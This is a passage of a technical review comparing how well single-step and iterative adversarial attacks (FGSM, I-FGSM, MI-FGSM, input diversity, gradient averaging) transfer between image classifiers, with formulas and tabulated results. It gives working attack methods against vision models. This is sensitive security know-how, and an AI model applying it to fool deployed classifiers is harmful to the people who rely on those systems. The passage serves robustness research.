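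The analogy is loose in several ways. Attacking one surrogate corresponds to training on a single example, which nobody would expect to generalise. Surrogates are also not independent samples, because engineers train them on the same photographs and often reuse designs. Yao and colleagues needed special tools to avoid the usual assumption of independence. A defended target may also come from a different distribution.

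FGSM doesn't fit the analogy well either. Engineers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, but FGSM is not equivalent to stopping I-FGSM early, because the two attacks differ in step size as well as in the number of steps. With ten steps and ε = 16, I-FGSM moves each pixel by 1.6 in its first step, whereas FGSM moves it by 16.

### MI-FGSM

Dong and colleagues' remedy was momentum, a standard technique in training that combines the current gradient with earlier ones. Their attack, MI-FGSM, starts from the clean image with g₀ = 0. At each step it computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image, dₜ = ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y), and then applies two lines:

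$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The fraction in the first line divides the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that the gradient added at each step has the same total size. Dong and colleagues included this division because they noticed that the gradient's size varies between steps. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is usually small while the network assigns the correct class a high probability and larger once it misclassifies the input, so without the division the late gradients could outweigh the early ones. I-FGSM does not need the division because the sign function discards the size of each entry.

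The term μgₜ is the running sum from the previous step, scaled by a decay factor μ. Setting μ to 0 leaves only the current gradient, which makes the attack I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the running sum weights all past gradients equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1.

The second line moves each pixel by α = ε/T in the direction given by the sign of the running sum. With a single step (T = 1), there are no earlier gradients, and the attack is FGSM.

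In an invented example, a pixel's normalised gradient alternates between 5 and −3 millionths over ten steps of size 1.6. For simplicity, the gradients are the same for both attacks.

| Step | Gradient | Running sum | Total change, I-FGSM | Total change, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 10 | −3 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

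I-FGSM moves the pixel back and forth and leaves it where it started. The running sum never turns negative, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel to the edge of the budget. Neither result would change if the gradient were 5 for the first five steps and −3 for the last five. Momentum smooths out oscillation, but it can also override a lasting change in the surrogate's gradient.

### What momentum did to transfer

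Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16, using ten steps for I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, white-box success was 72.3% for FGSM and 100% for both multi-step attacks. On Inception v4, target error was 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's target error in most pairs tested. It helped much less against networks from ensemble adversarial training. On the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, MI-FGSM's target error stayed below 16% with every single surrogate.

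They repeated the comparison with an L2 budget of 16√N, where N is the number of pixel values. The table gives error rates in percent with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

| Network | Single step | Multi-step | Multi-step with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 76.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 67.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3 | 27.5 | 56.1 |
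| Inception v3, ensemble-trained, first version | 34.6 | 17.5 | 44.4 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained, second version | 34.9 | 19.2 | 45.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 26.2 | 10.9 | 33.9 |

Momentum gave the best transfer in every row, and also with the other three surrogates. The single-step attack consistently beat the plain multi-step attack only against ensemble-trained targets, where it won all twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. Across the twelve pairs of ordinary networks, each attack won six. Even in the main test, with the L∞ budget, I-FGSM beat FGSM in two pairs, from Inception v4 to Inception v3 and from Inception ResNet v2 to Inception v3.

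Smoothing alone does not obviously explain why momentum beats FGSM. In the three-pixel example, four steps of MI-FGSM would move the third pixel up three times and down once, leaving it at +8. This would raise the surrogate's loss by 320 and the loss of the target without the linking term by 448, both halfway between the FGSM and I-FGSM results. On real targets, MI-FGSM did better than either FGSM or I-FGSM. The gradients computed after the first step must therefore contain something that helps against other networks, as long as the attack doesn't follow each one separately.

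### More steps

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's success rate on the three other ordinary networks gradually fell with more steps, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. On Inception v3 itself, the two attacks had matching success rates.

They took this as proof that I-FGSM overfits, as the conjecture would predict. But because α = ε/T, each point on these curves comes from a separate run with its own step size, from one step of 16 to ten steps of 1.6. Smaller steps give pixels more chances to reverse direction, which shortens the perturbation. A decline in transfer could therefore come from overfitting, shorter perturbations or both.

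The paper's first version reports results for longer runs. Dong and colleagues attacked eight networks together, four of them adversarially trained, and tested the resulting images on two others. The table gives top-1 error in percent.

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM, 4 steps | I-FGSM, 20 steps | MI-FGSM, 4 steps | MI-FGSM, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 42.8 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
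| DenseNet | 56.2 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 76.1 | 82.9 |

On DenseNet, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM after four steps but worse after 20, so whether a single-step attack transfers better can depend on how many steps the iterative attack takes. With momentum, the extra steps slightly improved transfer here, but *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM and other attacks that accumulate gradients do not benefit from more iterations.

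### Holes, stable directions and length

To explain the effect of momentum, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is near 1 when the attack keeps moving in the same direction. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. They connected this result to the picture by Liu and colleagues in which VGG-16 had a small hole of misclassified points that no other network shared. They argued that I-FGSM easily falls into such holes and that a steadier direction helps MI-FGSM get out of them.

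The cosine measurement only weakly supports this explanation. With μ = 1, the running sum after ten steps shares nine of its ten terms with the previous sum, so its direction would be fairly stable whether or not the surrogate had any holes. Dong and colleagues did not measure how often either attack ended in a hole. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) later used the same cosine measurement for an attack that also averages gradients over several random transformations of the image. That attack's success is further evidence that steadier directions go with better transfer, but it doesn't show why.

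Dong and colleagues also briefly suggested that stable directions make the perturbation longer in L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. For example, MI-FGSM changes the alternating pixel by 16, while I-FGSM leaves it unchanged. Length could explain much of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, but not its lead over FGSM, whose perturbations are already about as long as the budget allows. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) similarly points out that if length were all that mattered, I-FGSM could never transfer better than FGSM.

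They also varied the budget ε from 1 to 40 with a step size of 1, again using Inception v3 as the surrogate. FGSM's white-box success fell at large budgets, as expected if the straight-line approximation were breaking down. On ResNet-152, the success of all three attacks grew roughly linearly with ε, and MI-FGSM's grew fastest. Momentum therefore lets an attacker reach a given success rate on the target with a smaller perturbation.

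### Several surrogates at once

If the analogy holds, attacking several networks at once should also reduce overfitting, as more training data does. Dong and colleagues attacked three networks together and tested the images on a fourth. They averaged the networks' logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and computed the gradient of the resulting loss.

| Held-out target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
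|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 |

I-FGSM beat FGSM on every target even without momentum. The order was the same when the held-out target was an ensemble-trained network, with six surrogates and 20 steps. On the first ensemble-trained Inception v3, for example, the error was 15.4% for FGSM, 18.6% for I-FGSM and 37.6% for MI-FGSM. However, I-FGSM computed on eight networks had lost to FGSM on VGG-16. Still, these results strongly support the overfitting account. I-FGSM takes the same kind of steps whether it has one surrogate or three, but a peak that three networks share is less likely to be peculiar to any of them.

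MI-FGSM with eight surrogates and ten steps won the untargeted attack track of the 2017 NIPS competition, and a targeted version won the targeted track. The organisers ran every attack against every defence and ranked the attacks by how often they fooled the defences (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The eight surrogates included the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on which many of the defences were built, so this was not a pure test of transfer.

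### Random resizing and padding

The remaining remedy from training is data augmentation, where engineers show the network randomly altered versions of each image so that it cannot rely on incidental detail. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied it to attacks. Before each gradient, their attack makes a random choice. With probability p it alters the current image, and otherwise it leaves the image alone:

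$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y))\}$$

Here T enlarges the 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size below 330 by 330, then randomly pads it with zeros to exactly 330 by 330. Backpropagation runs through both operations, so the gradient is still taken with respect to the original image's pixels. The surrogate receives the image at a slightly different size and position each time, so a perturbation that works only at one exact alignment gains little from one step to the next. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

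They used 5,000 images that all seven test networks classified correctly, with ε = 15, α = 1, p = 0.5 and about 18 steps. The averages below, in percent, cover four surrogates, each tested on the three other ordinary networks and on three ensemble-trained ones.

| Attack | White-box success | Error, ordinary targets | Error, ensemble-trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.3 | 23.9 | 7.4 |
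| I-FGSM | 99.2 | 15.6 | 3.3 |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 98.7 | 36.9 | 6.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.3 | 41.4 | 10.7 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 98.7 | 65.3 | 18.5 |

On ordinary targets, input diversity raised I-FGSM's error by 21 points, momentum raised it by 26, and the two together raised it by 50. Since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, the two methods probably help in different ways. Against ensemble-trained targets, input diversity alone doubled I-FGSM's low error but still left it below FGSM's in eight of the twelve pairs and tied in one.

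That changed when Xie and colleagues computed the attack on six networks and tested it on a held-out seventh. In this setup, random input transformations (input diversity) helped more than momentum. On the first ensemble-trained Inception v3, the error was 12.9% for I-FGSM, 22.8% with momentum, 36.3% with input diversity and 44.6% with both.

Later papers cite Xie and colleagues for the claim that multi-step attacks transfer worse than single-step ones. In their experiments, FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in all 24 pairs of different networks. They attribute the difference to overfitting in their introduction, but they only compared success rates after a fixed number of steps and did not test that explanation. Lin and colleagues also found that FGSM transferred better from Inception v3 to Inception v4, with a success rate of 26.7% compared with 20.7% for I-FGSM. PGD with a random start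 reached only 17.3%, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that a random start reduces transfer.

Xie and colleagues provide evidence that additional steps can help. Using input diversity and again six surrogates, they varied the number of steps from 15 to 31 while holding the step size at 1, so the longer attacks extended the same procedure, unlike those in Dong and colleagues' curves. At ε = 15, a pixel can reach the edge of the budget in 15 steps, so later steps mainly revise the perturbation within that budget. Success rates kept rising on both the surrogates and the held-out targets. When they added momentum, success rates stopped rising on adversarially trained targets but continued to rise on the others.

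An attacker who varies the surrogate or smooths its gradients can take many steps and still do better than FGSM on ordinary targets, so iteration alone does not prevent transfer. I-FGSM's weakness comes from repeatedly fitting one unchanging surrogate, or from something that accompanies this, such as the shorter perturbation.

### Why altering the image might work

Xie and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same images have similar decision boundaries. A perturbation that still works after small changes to the image would then work throughout a region near the boundary, so it would be more likely to fool a second network. They left this hypothesis to be tested later. It is consistent with the 2016 printing and blurring experiments, in which I-FGSM's images were fragile.

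Lin and colleagues attributed the benefit to extra surrogates. If a transformation T barely changes the loss of a network f, then f(T(x)) acts as a new network that takes almost no extra computation to create. Varying T during an attack therefore approximates attacking several surrogates. They found that dividing all the pixel values by 2, 4 or 8 barely changed the loss, so they averaged the gradients over five copies of the image at different scales. Adding this to a variant of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image raised the error on Inception v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%.

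Xie and colleagues tested the attacks outside the usual set of networks, on defences from the NIPS competition. They reported that MI-FGSM fooled six of the competition's entries and baselines 66.4% of the time on average, and 73.0% with input diversity. But three of the six were among the attack's surrogates. On the other three, the leading defences, the average was 35.7% without input diversity and 51.4% with it. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, came against a defence that itself used random resizing and padding, so part of the improvement came from using the same transformation in the attack. Against the winning defence, which removed noise from the image, the gain was only 5 points.

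Input diversity has since become close to a default in transfer attacks, but whether it helps depends on the surrogate. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, added it to ten-step MI-FGSM at ε = 16. Average success on four ImageNet targets rose from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but fell from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one.

Jiang and Chen propose that resizing distorts the gradient on every surrogate but also averages out noise. In their account, an adversarially trained network's gradient has little noise to remove, unlike an ordinary network's, so resizing only distorts it. They measured both effects but call the explanation only a candidate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, input diversity changed attack success by at most 1.5 points.

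## 2018 and 2019: a contrary result and the conditions that decide which attack wins

### Multi-step attacks ahead in most pairs

By early 2018, most comparisons that used one ImageNet surrogate and plain I-FGSM had found that FGSM transferred better. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* then reported that a multi-step attack transferred better than FGSM for most pairs of surrogate and target models, even without momentum, random input changes or extra surrogates.

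The test used two networks from each of three families. A VGG network passes the signal through a single chain of layers. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, and a DenseNet gives each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Each of the six networks served as the surrogate for the other five, giving 30 pairs. The attacks were run on 5,000 images that all six networks classified correctly, with a budget of ε = 15 and, for I-FGSM, five steps of size 5. With that many images, chance rarely produces a difference of more than 2 points.

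I-FGSM won 22 of the 30 pairs, often by a lot. From DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161, FGSM's success rate was 38.5% and I-FGSM's was 73.6%. FGSM won the other eight pairs, all of which had a VGG surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet target. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, for example, FGSM reached 35.5% and I-FGSM 26.8%. The table gives average unfiltered target errors in percent.

| Surrogate and target | Pairs | FGSM | I-FGSM |
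|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 6 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| ResNet or DenseNet to another family | 16 | 40.2 | 51.3 |
| VGG to another family | 8 | 21.4 | 16.6 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the better attack depends on how similar the two networks are. I-FGSM's largest gains did come when both networks belonged to the same family. This also fits the overfitting conjecture, since a target from the surrogate's family is more likely to share the features that later steps exploit.

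But similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why I-FGSM won from ResNet-18 to VGG-13, by 58.0% to 51.8%, and lost from VGG-13 to ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues argued for much the same reason that similar decision boundaries can't fully explain transfer in general. I-FGSM images computed on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but images computed on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Something about VGG networks as surrogates must also affect which attack wins.

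The conclusion also fits badly with the first measurements. If similarity always favoured I-FGSM, it should have won easily among the closely related Inception networks that Kurakin and colleagues tested, but it lost on every pair. The two teams ran I-FGSM with quite different settings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### How far a pixel can travel

In T steps of size α, I-FGSM can move a pixel a total distance of Tα, counting moves in both directions. The ratio of this distance to ε determines how far a pixel can backtrack and still reach the edge of the budget. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, so their ratio was exactly 1, and a pixel could reach the edge only if its gradient had the same sign at every step. With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that reverses once ends at 12.8 instead of 16.

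Wu and colleagues use five steps of size 5, which total 25, or 1.67 times their budget of 15. A pixel whose first step goes the wrong way moves to −5, 0, 5, 10 and then 15, so it still reaches the limit of 15. With these settings, I-FGSM can reverse early steps without losing as much of the perturbation.

The table compares the ratio with the results on undefended targets. The lead is FGSM's average error minus I-FGSM's, in percentage points, so a negative number means I-FGSM did better. The last row comes from a second experiment by Wu and colleagues on five networks from the same three families.

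| Experiment | Steps × size | Budget | Travel ÷ budget | Pairs FGSM won | FGSM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 10 × 1.6 | 16 | 1.0 | 10 of 12 | 4.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | about 18 × 1 | 15 | 1.2 | 12 of 12 | 8.3 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 20 × 1 | 16 | 1.25 | 12 of 12 | 4.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, first test | 5 × 5 | 15 | 1.67 | 8 of 30 | −9.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, second test | 100 × 1 | 15 | 6.67 | 6 of 20 | −7.8 |

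FGSM led in the three experiments with a ratio of 1.25 or less, and I-FGSM led in the two with a ratio of 1.67 or more. Within each group the ratio doesn't predict the size of the lead. The last two rows also suggest that small steps don't explain why I-FGSM trailed in the other three experiments, because it led with many small steps as well as with a few large ones.

This is an inference across separate papers, none of which makes the comparison, and it is confounded by the choice of networks. The three experiments that FGSM won relied mostly on Inception networks, while Wu and colleagues used none. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, whose settings give a ratio of 1, partly addresses this problem because FGSM won clearly from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. In Wu and colleagues' closest pair, ResNet-101 to a VGG-16, I-FGSM won with 40.0% to FGSM's 33.1%. The winner changed although the network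 families were the same, as expected from the ratio. But the two tests also differed in their images, their trained weights and, slightly, their budgets. Later researchers ran a cleaner test, keeping the networks fixed and changing only the steps.

The VGG exception was also smaller in the 100-step experiment. Across the six pairs with a VGG surrogate and a target from another family, FGSM averaged 24.2% and I-FGSM 22.5%, a gap of less than 2 points, down from nearly 5 in the first test.

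### Targeted attacks

The single-step attack had no advantage when the goal was to produce a particular wrong class. Dong and colleagues tested targeted attacks with six surrogates and a large budget of 48, using 20 steps for the iterative attacks. FGSM produced the chosen class on at most 0.5% of images, both on the surrogates themselves and on held-out ordinary networks. On those held-out networks, I-FGSM succeeded on 3.3% to 9.0% of images without momentum and 11.4% to 17.6% with it. All three attacks stayed below 1% against ensemble-trained targets.

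The gradient at the clean image mostly gives a direction away from the true class. Reaching one particular class out of 1,000 usually requires changing direction along the way, which a single-step attack can't do.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps separately for targeted I-FGSM. They computed the attacks on three groups of surrogates with ε = 20, and counted an attack as successful if the target model ranked the chosen class in its top five. A step size of about 15, three-quarters of the budget, worked best, and both smaller and larger steps did worse. At that size, three steps can move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other.

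With a step size of 5, running the attack for more iterations reduced its success on the target models, as the 2016 conjecture predicts. The decline can't come from a shrinking step here, as it could in Dong and colleagues' curves. With the larger step, more iterations helped. Wu and colleagues suggested that an attack with small steps settles into a solution that overfits the surrogates, while one with large steps keeps exploring regions that depend less on any one model, but they said they could not fully explain the result. The result also limits the travel argument, because traveling farther in small steps made this targeted attack less successful.

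### The length of the perturbation

The distance an attack travels matters partly because it affects the L2 norm of the final perturbation. At ε = 16, FGSM's perturbation of a 299 by 299 colour image has an L2 norm of 16 × √(299 × 299 × 3), or about 8,290.

Suppose instead that I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6, and that each pixel moves one way in eight steps and the other way in two. Each pixel's net change is then (8 − 2) × 1.6 = 9.6, and the L2 norm is about 4,970. This is only 60% of FGSM's norm, although both attacks had the same budget and each pixel's gradient had the same sign in most steps. If each step's sign were random, the typical net change would be 1.6 × √10, or about 5.1, which is 32% of FGSM's.

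With α = ε/T, the final perturbation is the average of T full-size sign perturbations, one for each gradient. *Looking From the Future* (2024) notes that this average is shorter than a single sign perturbation unless all T agree, which happens only if the function is strictly linear.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, argued that FGSM transfers better because its perturbations are larger in L2 norm. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. At ε = 16, this was about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum, while FGSM reaches nearly the maximum of 16. If PGD had taken ten steps of 1.6, a value of 7 would mean that each pixel moved in the same direction in about seven of the ten steps. On this view, much of the improvement credited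 to better technique comes from a larger L2 perturbation within the same L∞ limit.

They tested the idea with seven optimisation algorithms, four surrogates and nine targets, stopping every attack at the same loss on the surrogate. Attacks from algorithms that produced larger perturbations mostly transferred better. Adding a term that rewarded distance from the clean image improved transfer in every case. When they instead stopped each attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, attacks from nearly all algorithms transferred about equally well.

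The results for momentum strengthen the case. When the attacks stopped at equal loss, plain momentum produced some of the shortest perturbations and some of the worst transfer. Momentum had improved transfer a great deal in Dong and colleagues' tests, where it lengthened the perturbation.

But all seven attacks were multi-step, so the experiment did not compare single-step and multi-step attacks at equal perturbation size. It also matched the attacks at a root-mean-square change of 15, close to the budget of 16. This is possible only if the great majority of pixels change by the full budget or close to it, so the perturbations had little room to differ except in their signs.

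### What remains when the L2 budget is the same

Two earlier experiments come closer to the comparison that Chen and colleagues left out. The table gives averages, in percent, of Dong and colleagues' single-surrogate results under their L∞ and L2 budgets.

| Targets | L∞, one step | L∞, ten steps | L2, one step | L2, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6 | 24.2 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble-trained | 10.6 | 7.0 | 33.3 | 21.9 |

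Under the L2 budget, the single-step attack's lead of about 4 points on ordinary targets disappears, but its lead on ensemble-trained targets grows from under 4 points to more than 11.

Even with an equal L2 budget, however, the two attacks can produce perturbations of different lengths. The single-step attack uses the whole budget in one step. The multi-step attack takes ten steps, each a tenth as long, which add up to the full length only if they all point in the same direction. Its perturbation was therefore probably still shorter when it tied with the single-step attack on ordinary targets, and this difference may partly explain its poor results on ensemble-trained targets.

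When the attack used six surrogates, the norm used for the budget could also change which attack transferred better. I-FGSM beat FGSM on all three ensemble-trained targets under the L∞ budget, but FGSM won on all three under the L2 budget, for example by 32.4% to 19.9% on Inception ResNet v2. A claim that one attack transfers better than the other is therefore incomplete without the norm that limits them.

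Liu and colleagues had matched the average length of the distortions, and found that a single step along the gradient transferred nearly as well as a long optimisation. They also reported that FGSM's images transferred worse than either. This is evidence against the idea that single-step attacks inherently transfer better, though the distortions in that test were larger than usual.

Perturbation length, measured by the L2 norm, explains part of FGSM's advantage. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, transfer from ResNet-50 rose closely with the L2 norm of I-FGSM's perturbation. But length alone can't decide which attack wins, because I-FGSM won 22 of Wu and colleagues' 30 pairs. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that the parts of a multi-step perturbation interact more than those of a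 single-step perturbation do, even when the L2 norms are equal. The interaction between two parts is how much more they raise the surrogate's loss together than they do separately.

### Rough loss surfaces

The direction of a perturbation also matters, and Wu and colleagues had a theory about why some directions transfer poorly. A well-trained network's loss may follow a broad slope that other accurate networks share, but also have many small bumps of its own. The gradient at a single point combines the effects of the broad slope and the nearest bump, so if the bumps are steep, it may be a poor guide to the slope. Earlier researchers had called such noisy gradients "shattered".

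The proposed remedy is to average the gradient over a neighbourhood:

$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x J(x+\xi, y)\right]$$

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel. Averaging the gradient over this noise gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. In practice, the attacker adds noise to m copies of the image and averages their gradients.

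An invented example shows how much averaging can help. Suppose a gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a rough part of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the gradient and the shared part is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If the rough part is independent from one copy to the next, averaging over 20 copies shrinks it to 3/√20, or about 0.67, and leaves the shared part unchanged. The cosine then rises to about 0.83.

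Wu and colleagues measured the corresponding cosine on 5,000 images for two pairs of real networks, VGG-13 to VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 to VGG-13. The averaged gradient was closer than the raw gradient to the target's gradient, and the similarity rose steadily with the number of copies averaged.

They also examined one photograph, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. They split ResNet-34's raw gradient into a part along the averaged gradient and a part at right angles to it. A small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. Moving along the averaged gradient also fooled DenseNet-121 easily, but even a large move in the other direction did not. This is what overfitting to the surrogate would look like in a single gradient, before an attack has taken any steps.

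### The variance-reduced attack

Wu and colleagues' variance-reduced attack replaces the gradient in FGSM or I-FGSM with its average. On ImageNet, they used σ = 15 and m = 20, with ε = 15. Because the noise was about as large as the entire budget, the average reflected the loss over the whole area in which the attack could move, not just close to the image.

The multi-step attacks each used 100 gradients per image. The plain version took 100 steps of size 1, and the variance-reduced version took five steps of size 5, with 20 noisy copies at each step. The table gives the target error in percent, averaged over 20 pairs of networks.

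| | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 39.5 | 65.0 |
| Multi-step | 47.4 | 71.6 |

The top row is more informative because only the gradient changes. Both single-step versions move practically every pixel by 15, so their perturbations have the same length, and the gain of more than 25 points must come from better signs.

Averaging helped the multi-step attack by about as much, although its step size changed too. So roughness seems to reduce transfer in general, and it doesn't explain why one step transfers better than many. Dong and colleagues had described FGSM as underfitting the surrogate, but these results suggest that its single gradient also contains much that is specific to the surrogate.

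A single step along an averaged gradient beat 100 plain steps in 18 of the 20 pairs, using a fifth as many gradients. The exceptions were the two pairs in which both networks were VGGs. For an attacker who can compute only a limited number of gradients, this suggests averaging some of them around one point instead of moving after every one.

Averaging also helped VGG surrogates. Against targets from other families, it raised the single-step error from 24.2% to 50.6% and the multi-step error from 22.5% to 49.4%. FGSM kept its slight lead, so a rough loss surface explains at most part of the VGG exception.

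Averaging gradients also worked in combination with momentum. On six pairs of networks, with five steps of size 5, average error was 58.2% with momentum, 69.8% with averaged gradients and 81.0% with both. Averaging required 20 times as many gradients, so the comparison was not equal.

The noise level, σ, needs some tuning. Too little noise leaves the bumps in place, and too much averages over regions too far from the image to be informative. The best σ was about 15 for ResNet-18 and about 20 for DenseNet-161. Averaging also can't create a shared slope that the surrogate lacks. When the surrogate on CIFAR-10 was LeNet, a small, old network with only 76.9% accuracy, averaging changed single-step success by at most 0.3 points. Between a ResNet and a DenseNet on the same images, it raised success from about 72% to about 90%.

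*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) later developed the same idea for multi-step attacks, using the variation among gradients around the image to adjust each step.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Wu and colleagues had connected transfer to the surrogate's loss surface mainly by experiment. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018, accepted for the 2019 USENIX conference), Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived three quantities that should affect transfer. They defined transfer as the target's loss on the adversarial image, so they did not have to choose between filtered and unfiltered success rates.

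Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient at the clean image and g the target's. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation for a linear surrogate is ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖, a step of length ε along its gradient. If the target's loss is also close to linear, it rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon \cdot \|g\|_2 \cdot \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise is therefore the budget multiplied by two numbers.

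Demontis and colleagues called ‖g‖ the size of the input gradients, S. It depends only on the target, and a perturbation of length ε can raise a linear loss by at most ε·S. They called cos θ the gradient alignment, R, which is the fraction of that maximum that the transferred attack achieves. With R = 0.2, for example, the target's loss rises by a fifth as much as it would under a white-box attack.

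The third quantity, V, is the variability of the loss landscape. It measures how much the surrogate's loss on an image would change if the attacker trained the surrogate again on a fresh sample of data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell^{\,2}] - \left(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell\,]\right)^2$$

Here ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and the averages are over different training sets D. If V is large, the peaks of the loss probably move from one training run to the next. A perturbation that climbs one of these peaks may then fail even against a network of the same design.

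The derivation for S and R uses only the gradients at the clean image, so it describes a single-step attack. V relates more to where a long attack ends up. Demontis and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of attack, but their analysis suggests when each should transfer well. One step should transfer well if the surrogate's and target's gradients at the clean image are well aligned. Further steps should help if the peaks in the surrogate's loss are also peaks for the target, and hurt if those peaks are accidents of the surrogate's training.

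### What the measurements found

Demontis and colleagues tested the three quantities on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, with linear classifiers, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. Random forests have no gradient to follow, so the researchers computed attacks only on the other three types of model, using a low-complexity and a high-complexity version of each. They limited how closely the low-complexity versions could fit their training data. They trained surrogates and targets on separate images and repeated the experiment ten times. Their attack followed the gradient until the loss stopped rising, which typically took more than a hundred steps.

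Less complex targets had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. Attacks transferred better from less complex surrogates, and the difference was statistically significant for every method tested. This held even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Attacks from surrogates with a high V transferred worse. When the gradients of the surrogate and target were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar, and the transferred attack was closer in effect to a white-box attack.

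The same main pattern appeared in a very different task, disguising malicious Android apps by adding up to 30 features. The attack could not remove features because the original app had to keep working.

These results suggest that running an attack for many steps does not by itself make it transfer badly. All the attacks ran until they stopped improving, and those computed on smooth surrogates still transferred well. Demontis and colleagues tried to maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer, arguing that confident attacks transfer better than ones that barely succeed. Kurakin and colleagues had instead suggested that attacks that are stronger on the surrogate might transfer less. Both can be right if a higher loss reflects features that other models share when the surrogate is smooth but not when it is rough.

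Smooth surrogates may also help partly because attacks on them produce longer perturbations. Attacks on the less complex surrogates needed larger changes to succeed, while the complex surrogates had peaks closer to the clean image, where an attack could stop early.

The experiments involved two-class problems and mostly small models, so they don't show how much each quantity matters on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues had seen that a more complex surrogate can also weaken FGSM, a single-step attack. On MNIST, they used networks of different depths as surrogates for one another. The attacks' average success rate fell from 63% when the surrogate had no hidden layers to 50% with two, 45% with four and 30% with eight.

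Later work studied how smoothness and alignment combine. *TRS* (2021) gives a lower bound on transfer that rises with the similarity of two models' gradients, and this connection is tighter for smoother models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that smoothness and alignment can also conflict. Adversarial training with a small budget quickly makes a surrogate smoother and reduces its alignment with ordinary targets only a little, so transfer improves. With a larger budget, smoothness barely increases further while alignment keeps falling, so transfer gets worse.

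## 2021 to 2026: long runs, flat maxima and the value of the first gradients

A ten-step attack computes its first gradient at the clean image and the other nine at images it has already altered. If multi-step attacks overfit the surrogate, the later gradients should help less against other networks than the early ones. Papers since 2021 seem to disagree about this. Some report large gains from attacks that run for hundreds of steps, and others report that gradients computed near the clean image transfer best.

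### Targeted attacks that stopped too early

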